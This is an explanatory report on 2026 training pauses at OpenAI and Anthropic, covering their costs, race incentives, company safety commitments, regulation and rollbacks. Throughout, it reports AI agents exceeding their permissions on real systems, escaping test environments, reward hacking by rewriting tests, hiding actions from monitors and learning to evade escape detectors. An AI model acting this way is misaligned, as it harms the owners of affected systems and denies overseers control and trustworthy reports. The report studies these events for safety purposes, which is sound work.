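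OpenAI responded much more slowly than its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts seemed to require. If this alert was one of those, the run should have stopped less than an hour after the model first got online, but it continued for nearly three hours. Noticing the problem took only a small part of that time, so better detection would have helped very little. OpenAI now reports stopping model output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to give the order.

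OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This was broader than the August pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that internal use of the company's most advanced models resumed along with RL training, so staff had apparently lost access to them too.

The rest of OpenAI kept working during the pause. On September 28, the company published its proposal for safety documentation before frontier RL runs continue, and the next day it held its developer conference in San Francisco.

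OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident, with no internet access for frontier runs.

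OpenAI paused most of its frontier training in September but abandoned the run involved in the incident, which it planned to replace with a new one.

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, five days after the incident, and announced on October 23 that training had restarted three weeks earlier. According to Condon, OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing other incidents that Friday, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI's report linked the pause to the events of September 20, but people reading the news that weekend could easily have concluded that the other incidents caused it.

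OpenAI didn't say how much this pause cost either. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company later described the decision as having a competitive cost.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic described its halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026. The earliest was in February, though outsiders didn't learn of it until six months later. Engineers saw signs of reward hacking in the RL run for a model called Mythos Preview, so they went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour, and resumed training.

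In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. An environment is a training task with the tools, files and grading program it needs. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Some let the model earn rewards by cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly.

The company had also found that it accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but hides why it acts as it does, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

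The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so training on existing ones may have continued. During that month Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned them to training only after fixing them. It also rebuilt its review process. This work took staff time, as did a separate security effort that began the same month. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

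Anthropic halted some RL training in the summer. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual protections against hacking for these tests to measure what the models could do.

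Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than the pause Anthropic described. The company didn't say what share of its training the higher-risk environments made up.

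During the pause, Anthropic built a program to detect attempts to get out of a training environment. The version used in training had to be adapted because RL reinforces whatever earns a good score. If a model loses points whenever the detector catches a violation, it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. Hacking tests don't have this problem because the model's weights don't change during a test.

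By August 31, Anthropic had resumed most RL training. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved detector was ready. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that some work was still paused. Restarting in stages let Anthropic continue the training it considered safe while it worked on the rest. The company did not say what the pause cost.

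Anthropic also ran an experiment relevant to whether such repairs are worth the delay. It trained a model on 80 real RL environments that it knew models could cheat on or had already cheated on. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its environment, attacked other simulated systems and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the simulated hacking tests.

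The experiment is reasonable evidence that cheating during training can make a model dangerous in other ways, and therefore that stopping to fix the tasks can reduce danger, but it used an extreme mixture of faulty tasks. About a month of checking had not removed every flaw from Anthropic's ordinary training. The July incidents happened after the freeze, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer.

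### What the halts show about feasibility

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped substantial parts of their frontier training for 11 days to several weeks, then resumed most of it. Their released models stayed available, and OpenAI released Astra within months. These pauses support the first two premises more directly than the records of hardware failures do, because they were deliberate, were made for safety, and lasted much longer than a restart.

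The evidence is mostly about RL. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's summer pause applied only to RL training, and reports of the September pause mention RL when they describe what resumed. None of the accounts describes a company interrupting a large pretraining run because of a dangerous gain in capability. Such a pause should be simpler to engineer, since pretraining has no unfinished tasks or outside tools to restore. The decision to pause could be harder, because managers would have to act on a test score rather than on agents misbehaving during the run.

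A pause was also easier to justify in RL than in pretraining because the models could do harm while they trained. Stopping the September run ended its model's access to the internet. Halting pretraining because a test found a dangerous ability would prevent only future harm, and managers who doubted the test might prefer to continue training while they checked it.

Most of the halts came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause followed incidents in which models had reached systems they weren't supposed to. The August pause followed both the Astra finding and an attack on another company. Anthropic's February rollback is more encouraging, because engineers noticed the cheating during the run and acted within days. But cheating is visible in a model's attempts at tasks, so it is easier to notice than a new ability the model hasn't yet used.

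These cases show that managers will stop training after a serious incident, and that OpenAI's managers slowed one model's development after a worrying test. They are weaker evidence of how managers would respond to a sudden jump in ability without an incident. The Astra finding came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when the company was already tightening its safeguards and a halt would have met less resistance than usual.

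Neither company has published a breakdown of what its halts cost, so outsiders can set only rough limits. If OpenAI spends about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and half of it goes to R&D, as assumed earlier, its R&D uses about $68 million of compute a day. If the September pause stopped only final training runs, and these account for a tenth of R&D compute, 11 days of halted work would represent about $75 million of compute. If it stopped all R&D, the figure would be about $750 million.

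The amount of wasted compute was probably well below the upper figure, since many smaller projects could continue and other jobs could use some of the freed machines. The delay to new models could have cost more than the idle machines, and staff who lost access to the best models would have worked more slowly. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI stopped, so they can't tell whether the pause was a minor expense or a serious sacrifice. The scale matters for the second premise, because holding back $75 million of compute doesn't show that a company would hold back ten times as much.

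### Whether outsiders can tell why a run stopped

Companies sometimes stop runs because the training is going badly, and to outsiders such a run can look much like an unsafe one. Anthropic's February rollback dealt with cheating, which makes a model both less trustworthy and less useful to customers. OpenAI's plan to replace the September run with a new one could also have made commercial sense if the old model had picked up habits that were hard to remove. A developer can have both safety and commercial reasons for stopping a run, and its announcement may mention only the safety reasons.

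OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to want to be seen as cautious. Nolan reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and described them as competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Investors may also worry less if a company says it paused a run for safety than if it admits that an expensive run failed.

There are good reasons, though, to believe the companies' accounts of what prompted the halts. Other organisations confirmed some of the incidents. Hugging Face was the victim of one, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters, and such admissions invite investigations. A company that wanted to hide a failed run could more easily say nothing, since outsiders rarely know when a run starts or is supposed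 to end.

The events of the pauses are much harder to check than their causes. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic's view was that it didn't need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its RL training for several weeks after the July incidents. If that pause began around the end of July, it was probably still in force, or had only just ended, when the company made the earlier statement. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. Still, readers in mid-August could not have known that both companies had halted training.

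The same problem makes it hard to know what other developers did. In early September, Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal a training pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had seen its models escape from test environments, but didn't mention a halt there. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers have stopped any training for safety reasons. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later, which shows how easily a halt can go unreported.

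An independent investigator with access to training records could establish when a run stopped, whether its results were already getting worse, and what the developer changed before resuming. Anthropic has agreed to give METR similar access to records of its models' activity for an investigation of the July incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

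Outside reviewers have also found problems that the companies missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A developer's statement that it is safe to resume is more credible when outsiders have checked it.

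### How critics responded

Some people close to the companies welcomed the pauses but wished they had come sooner. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the open letter in which AI company employees had called for a way to slow development. Roon added that next time the companies should act "proactively", before losing control of their models.

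Others doubted that the pauses were enough. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models more slowly and pausing some work, but that neither was stopping. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought. A two-week pause is long enough to repair a faulty test environment, but it may be too short to find out why several models behave badly in the same way.

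OpenAI said in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. The US government showed little interest in requiring pauses. President Trump told reporters the same week that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the temporary slowdowns "a good first step" but objected that the companies were making ad hoc decisions. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". OpenAI's framework at least commits the company in advance to having safeguards during development of a Critical model, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic published no trigger for its several-week pause and no test for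 resuming, so outsiders could not have predicted when it would begin or end.

Adler also said that companies needed to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Nolan published those remarks on September 2. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's automatic stop failed while one of its models was online.

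## Whether a company would stop while its rivals continue

The 2026 halts at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted several weeks at most, and most followed a serious incident. A halt over a worrying test result might have to last months while competitors catch up, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Managers would then have strong reasons to continue training, so any promise or law that could stop them would matter much more.

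### Why a company might keep going

A company that stops pays for the whole delay, while most of the added safety benefits other people. Suppose two companies are each training a model that might do harm. Halting either run costs its owner $200 million and reduces the expected damage to the world by $1.5 billion. Each company bears a tenth of any damage, whichever model causes it, so every halt saves each of them $150 million. With these invented figures, one company's choices look like this:

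| | Rival continues | Rival halts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company continues | No gain or loss | Gains $150 million |
| Company halts | Loses $50 million | Gains $100 million |

The company is $50 million better off if it continues, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue, although each would gain $100 million if both halted. Everyone else would gain $1.2 billion from each halt but has no say in either decision.

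Game theorists call the choice between stopping and continuing when rivals may not stop a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July, when more than 1,200 of their employees signed a letter saying that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing down. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

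*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to estimate how much safety companies would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n competing teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

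A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

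- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

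Surprisingly, the teams take more risks when they know more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

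| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages come from a model in which each team chooses once and the winner takes everything, so they aren't forecasts. Real AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that falls behind can keep selling its products and catch up later. A short delay therefore harms a real company much less than it would a team in the model.

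Even in the model, competition doesn't always lead to recklessness. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 2, two bitter rivals both choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's, because carelessness would not improve their chances of winning enough to justify the risk. So a company's willingness to halt should depend heavily on how far a halt would set it back.

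### How far behind a halt would leave a company

If METR's trend continues, with time horizons doubling about every 110 days, rivals' time horizons would grow by roughly 9% during a 14-day pause (2^(14/110) ≈ 1.09). A rival whose best model could handle 20-hour tasks at the start of the pause would have one that could handle tasks of about 22 hours by the end.

Longer halts cost much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The table uses a lead of three months.

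| Length of halt | Growth in rivals' time horizons | Effect on a three-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 9% | Uses up 16% of it |
| Six weeks | 30% | Uses up 47% of it |
| Six months | 215% | Turns it into a three-month deficit |

Few customers would notice a 9% difference, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates for individual models. The company's researchers could also keep improving their methods while the run was paused. But over four two-week pauses in a year, rivals' time horizons would grow by 42%. If progress sped up so that time horizons doubled every 55 days, they would grow by 19% during a single two-week pause.

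In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. To explain how much Anthropic was giving up, Amodei said that companies were a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic's delay is some of the best evidence that a company will slow down by itself, because its rivals hadn't agreed to wait and no recent emergency forced it to. However, it was a postponement, so Anthropic had no half-finished run to interrupt. Anthropic also announced the delay in an essay arguing for new AI laws, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had good reason to draw attention to its restraint.

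### Why a company might stop anyway

In the two-company example, each company suffers as much from its rival's disaster as from its own. In practice, the company whose model did the damage would face most of the lawsuits and lose the most customers. If it bore a fifth of the damage from its own model instead of a tenth, a halt would save it $300 million and cost it $200 million, leaving it $100 million better off even if its rival kept going.

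Legal liability can give a company a reason to stop even if its rivals continue. If it continues a run after its own tests reveal a danger, people harmed by the model can use the test results as evidence of negligence. However, no company can pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion would lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $500 billion one, so liability does least to discourage the worst risks.

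Employees have power too, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival. Andrew Freedman, who cofounded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using recruitment to put pressure on other companies. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own strategy, and recruits probably care more about some practices than others. Still, it is a plausible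 way for a careful company to benefit from its caution.

Executives may also fear what their models could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People who believe this have a personal reason to stop, since a disaster could hurt them and their families as well as their company.

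These pressures can easily outweigh the cost of a two-week pause. In the earlier example, the pause cost $200 million and the possible damage was $10 billion. A company that counted only a tenth of the damage would pause if the chance of danger were above 20%, and one that counted half would pause if it were above 4%.

A six-month pause of the same run, by contrast, would cost $2.4 billion, at about $13 million a day for idle machines and delay. A company that counted only a tenth of $10 billion in damage would lose money by pausing even if it were certain of the danger. If the possible damage were $100 billion, the same company would need to think the chance of danger was at least 24% to justify pausing. These figures leave out customers who switch to a rival with much better models and staff who leave to work on the frontier.

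Freedman similarly told Axios that the length of a pause would depend on market pressures and on how hard it was for a company to verify alignment internally. Difficult alignment problems are therefore especially risky, because they are the most likely to need a long halt and make it hardest for managers to know when they have done enough.

### What companies have promised

A company can commit to stopping before it is tempted to continue. Anthropic did this in 2023 with a policy that promised to pause scaling "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models of a certain level of danger. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that the system could require a temporary pause in training and that it would manage its finances so that it could afford one.

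Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026, explaining in part that AI companies hadn't reached the agreement about risks that it had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others moved forward, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

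Another objection to the old promise was that it was too rigid. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. A board member compared this to tying the company to the mast. Such a trigger is hard to apply when tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold.

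Anthropic's argument about weaker developers is reasonable when several companies have equally capable models, because a dangerous ability would then reach the world whether or not one of them paused. It is much weaker when one company is ahead. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it could stop for three months before any rival reached the same ability, which would give the world that much longer to prepare. The new policy partly addresses this case. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders considered it the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. But those leaders would judge both conditions themselves, and they could avoid a delay by concluding that a rival was about level.

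Critics were more worried about what the change meant for other promises. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some thought safety promises from any AI company were now worthless. Many also expected Anthropic to stop doing anything that seriously interfered with its business plans. Zvi asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

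Anthropic's later behaviour is evidence against the most pessimistic of these predictions. It paused some RL training for several weeks in the summer and then delayed its next pretraining run, though the new policy did not clearly require either. The critics are still right about reliability. The old promise had little value if Anthropic would drop it once competition made it hard to keep, because that is when outsiders most need to rely on it.

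OpenAI's promise covers fewer situations, since it applies to models at the Critical threshold. Its original *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, set separate thresholds for deployment and further training, a distinction Zvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and that its current framework required this.

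In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. AiNews warned that clauses like this could make safety standards depend on what other companies do. Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

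Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific about stopping. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it would pause further development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The September 2025 version calls for a response plan when a model reaches such a threshold, and Google's own governance bodies judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

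Sixteen companies, including these three, made a broader promise at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. This covers training. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the agreement gives governments no power to punish a company that ignores them.

| Promise | What would trigger a halt | Who decides | Who checks |
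| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leaders | The board, with outside reviewers for some risk reports |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical threshold without sufficient safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A board committee, with outside experts if OpenAI invites them |
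| Google DeepMind | No automatic trigger; a warning threshold leads to a response plan | Google's internal governance bodies | Mainly Google itself |
| Seoul commitments | The company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | Each company | No outside body with power to enforce them |

In every case, the company that would lose money from a halt decides whether to order one. In an early comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three set conditions for halting development. The companies said only that they intended to explore options for oversight by boards or third parties.

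Anthropic went further in September 2026, when Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training processes and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. The evaluators could tell the public if Anthropic ignored its own rules, which would make a broken promise much more embarrassing. Amodei's description of their role doesn't include the power to stop a run.

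### What the law can require

A California bill, SB 1047, came closest to legally requiring developers to be able to halt a training run. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting such a run, the developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the run and any copies of the model under its control, and to put in writing the conditions under which it would do so.

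The bill largely let developers choose the conditions for stopping, so it mainly required them to be able to stop. But the state's attorney general could have sued over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety and asked a court for an injunction, possibly including an order to halt training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

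A year later Newsom signed a more modest law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It does not require them to be able to shut down a run, and it gives no official the power to order a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the law built on voluntary policies like Anthropic's. In effect, California can punish a company for breaking a promise to halt only if the company put that promise in its framework.

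A company's promise to stop training may not be legally binding, even if the company has published it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and European rules. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed publicly and, for some risks, to models that its own staff use. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models during development are in the separate *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says sometimes goes beyond legal requirements.

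The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what the example pause costs in two hours. A company deciding whether to halt would probably worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter as written. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to run lighter tests at suitable points, which can include points during training. OpenAI's framework gives two examples of such points: the release of an updated model, and any reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. A sudden gain in capability during training might count as such a reason, if OpenAI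 noticed it and considered the model covered.

Under the code, a company therefore commits to halting a dangerous run, but it decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission can investigate, and under the AI Act it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $81 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, as much as the six-month pause in the example would cost. A fine that large would matter to any company if the Commission could impose it for continuing to train.

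It isn't clear that the European Commission could order a company to halt a training run. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but some of its rules for general-purpose models cover a model's whole life. A company could argue that a run still in progress falls within the exemption. The Commission's clearest powers apply once the company tries to sell the model.

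Both companies say they want stronger US laws. Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and said governments should set shared rules for when to slow or stop development. Amodei proposed a federal law with outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Until Congress acts, the main constraints on an American company that wants to continue a dangerous run are its own promises, the threat of lawsuits and public anger.

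### Attempts to slow down together

If all the leading companies halted together, none of them would fall behind the others. In the two-company example, each would gain $100 million from a joint halt, although each would still be tempted to continue in secret.

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. When the letter came out, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories included Amodei and several other leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies later endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

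The letter didn't ask anyone to pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it argued that no single company or country could slow things down alone. Yet within weeks OpenAI paused some of its most important training on its own. The argument is much more convincing for a halt of many months than for a two-week pause, but a company that doesn't want to stop can use it as an excuse in either case.

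Companies that try to coordinate a pause also risk violating antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements don't usually prove an agreement by themselves, since each leader could have reached the same view independently. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing a joint pause, because lawyers may later demand records of the conversation.

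Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman said that work on safety didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

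Under antitrust law, a company is safest stopping alone, which is also the most expensive way to stop. An agreement among rivals on safety standards is probably easier to defend than one on dates or speed, because each company could still move as fast as it liked once it met the standard.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

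OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss from pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the enmity in the race model. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki argues that companies can manipulate ordinary benchmarks more easily than perplexity. OpenAI has published its own scores over time.

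Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, was more doubtful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He argued that perplexity doesn't closely track everything a model can do, that companies could manipulate it too, and that they might respond to a limit by putting more effort into later stages of training. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures.

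These objections are especially serious when a model suddenly gains one dangerous skill. In the earlier pretraining example, a model's average loss fell by only 0.00045 when it learned a new skill, which would lower its perplexity by less than 0.05%. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the gain, so companies would still need to test for particular abilities.

Publishing the scores before anyone has agreed to the limits is also risky. In the race model, two moderately hostile teams chose complete safety when nobody knew any team's capability, but had a 42% chance of disaster when everyone did. A company that sees a rival just behind it may decide not to pause. Under a binding agreement, the same scores could help companies check that everyone was keeping to it, although a rival could keep its best model's score secret.

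OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet amount to such an agreement. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already called in 2023 for public standards on when a company should stop a training run. More than three years later, OpenAI still hadn't proposed where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that kept training.

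## Going back to an earlier checkpoint or giving up the run

A company that stops a dangerous run still has a partly trained model in storage. Pausing the run does not remove anything the model has learned. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or abandoning the run can remove at least some of that learning, but the same danger may return unless the developer changes something before training again.

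### What a rollback removes

A rollback removes whatever the model has learned since the checkpoint. But the run also returns to its old place in the training data, so the model will train on the same batches again and probably learn much the same things, just as the K2 Team's loss spike kept coming back. To get a different result, engineers have to change the data, the tasks or the rewards, or add training meant to improve the model's alignment.

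A rollback changes only the model's weights. If the model altered a grading program or left files on a shared machine, engineers must undo those changes separately. The model's outputs can be harder to deal with because developers often use them to train later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Months later, staff traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers entered the training data for later models.

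OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI addressed the problem in that model by adding an instruction to its prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool. Returning to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5 would not have helped by itself, because the remaining training data contained mentions of goblins.

### A bad habit that appears during RL

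Imagine a developer that has spent $600 million on pretraining and is running a 50-day RL stage at $8 million a day. On day 30, engineers find that the model often passes its programming tests by rewriting them. The pretrained weights are still in storage, so the developer can restart the RL stage without repeating the $600 million of pretraining. Repeating the 30 days of RL would cost $240 million. If engineers can show that the checkpoint from day 20 is sound, they need to repeat only ten days, for $80 million. Anthropic's February rollback was a small case of this, and lost three days of training.

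Repeating the stage without changes would be a gamble. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs in which small models solved programming problems and could also earn full reward by cheating. In most of the runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. Runs with the same starting model and settings differed in the step at which the model first cheated in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner.

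The settings made a large difference. Cheating took over earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, probably because a rare trick had more chances to turn up and earn a reward. It also tended to take over earlier when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come at the end, when few honest solutions compete with the cheating ones.

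The researchers built a simulator of this process from a few cheap runs and used it to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four more ordinary orderings. A developer repeating an RL stage could therefore get nearly twice as much training out of the same tasks before the cheating returned. The loophole would remain, though, and the result comes from models with at most 4 billion weights.

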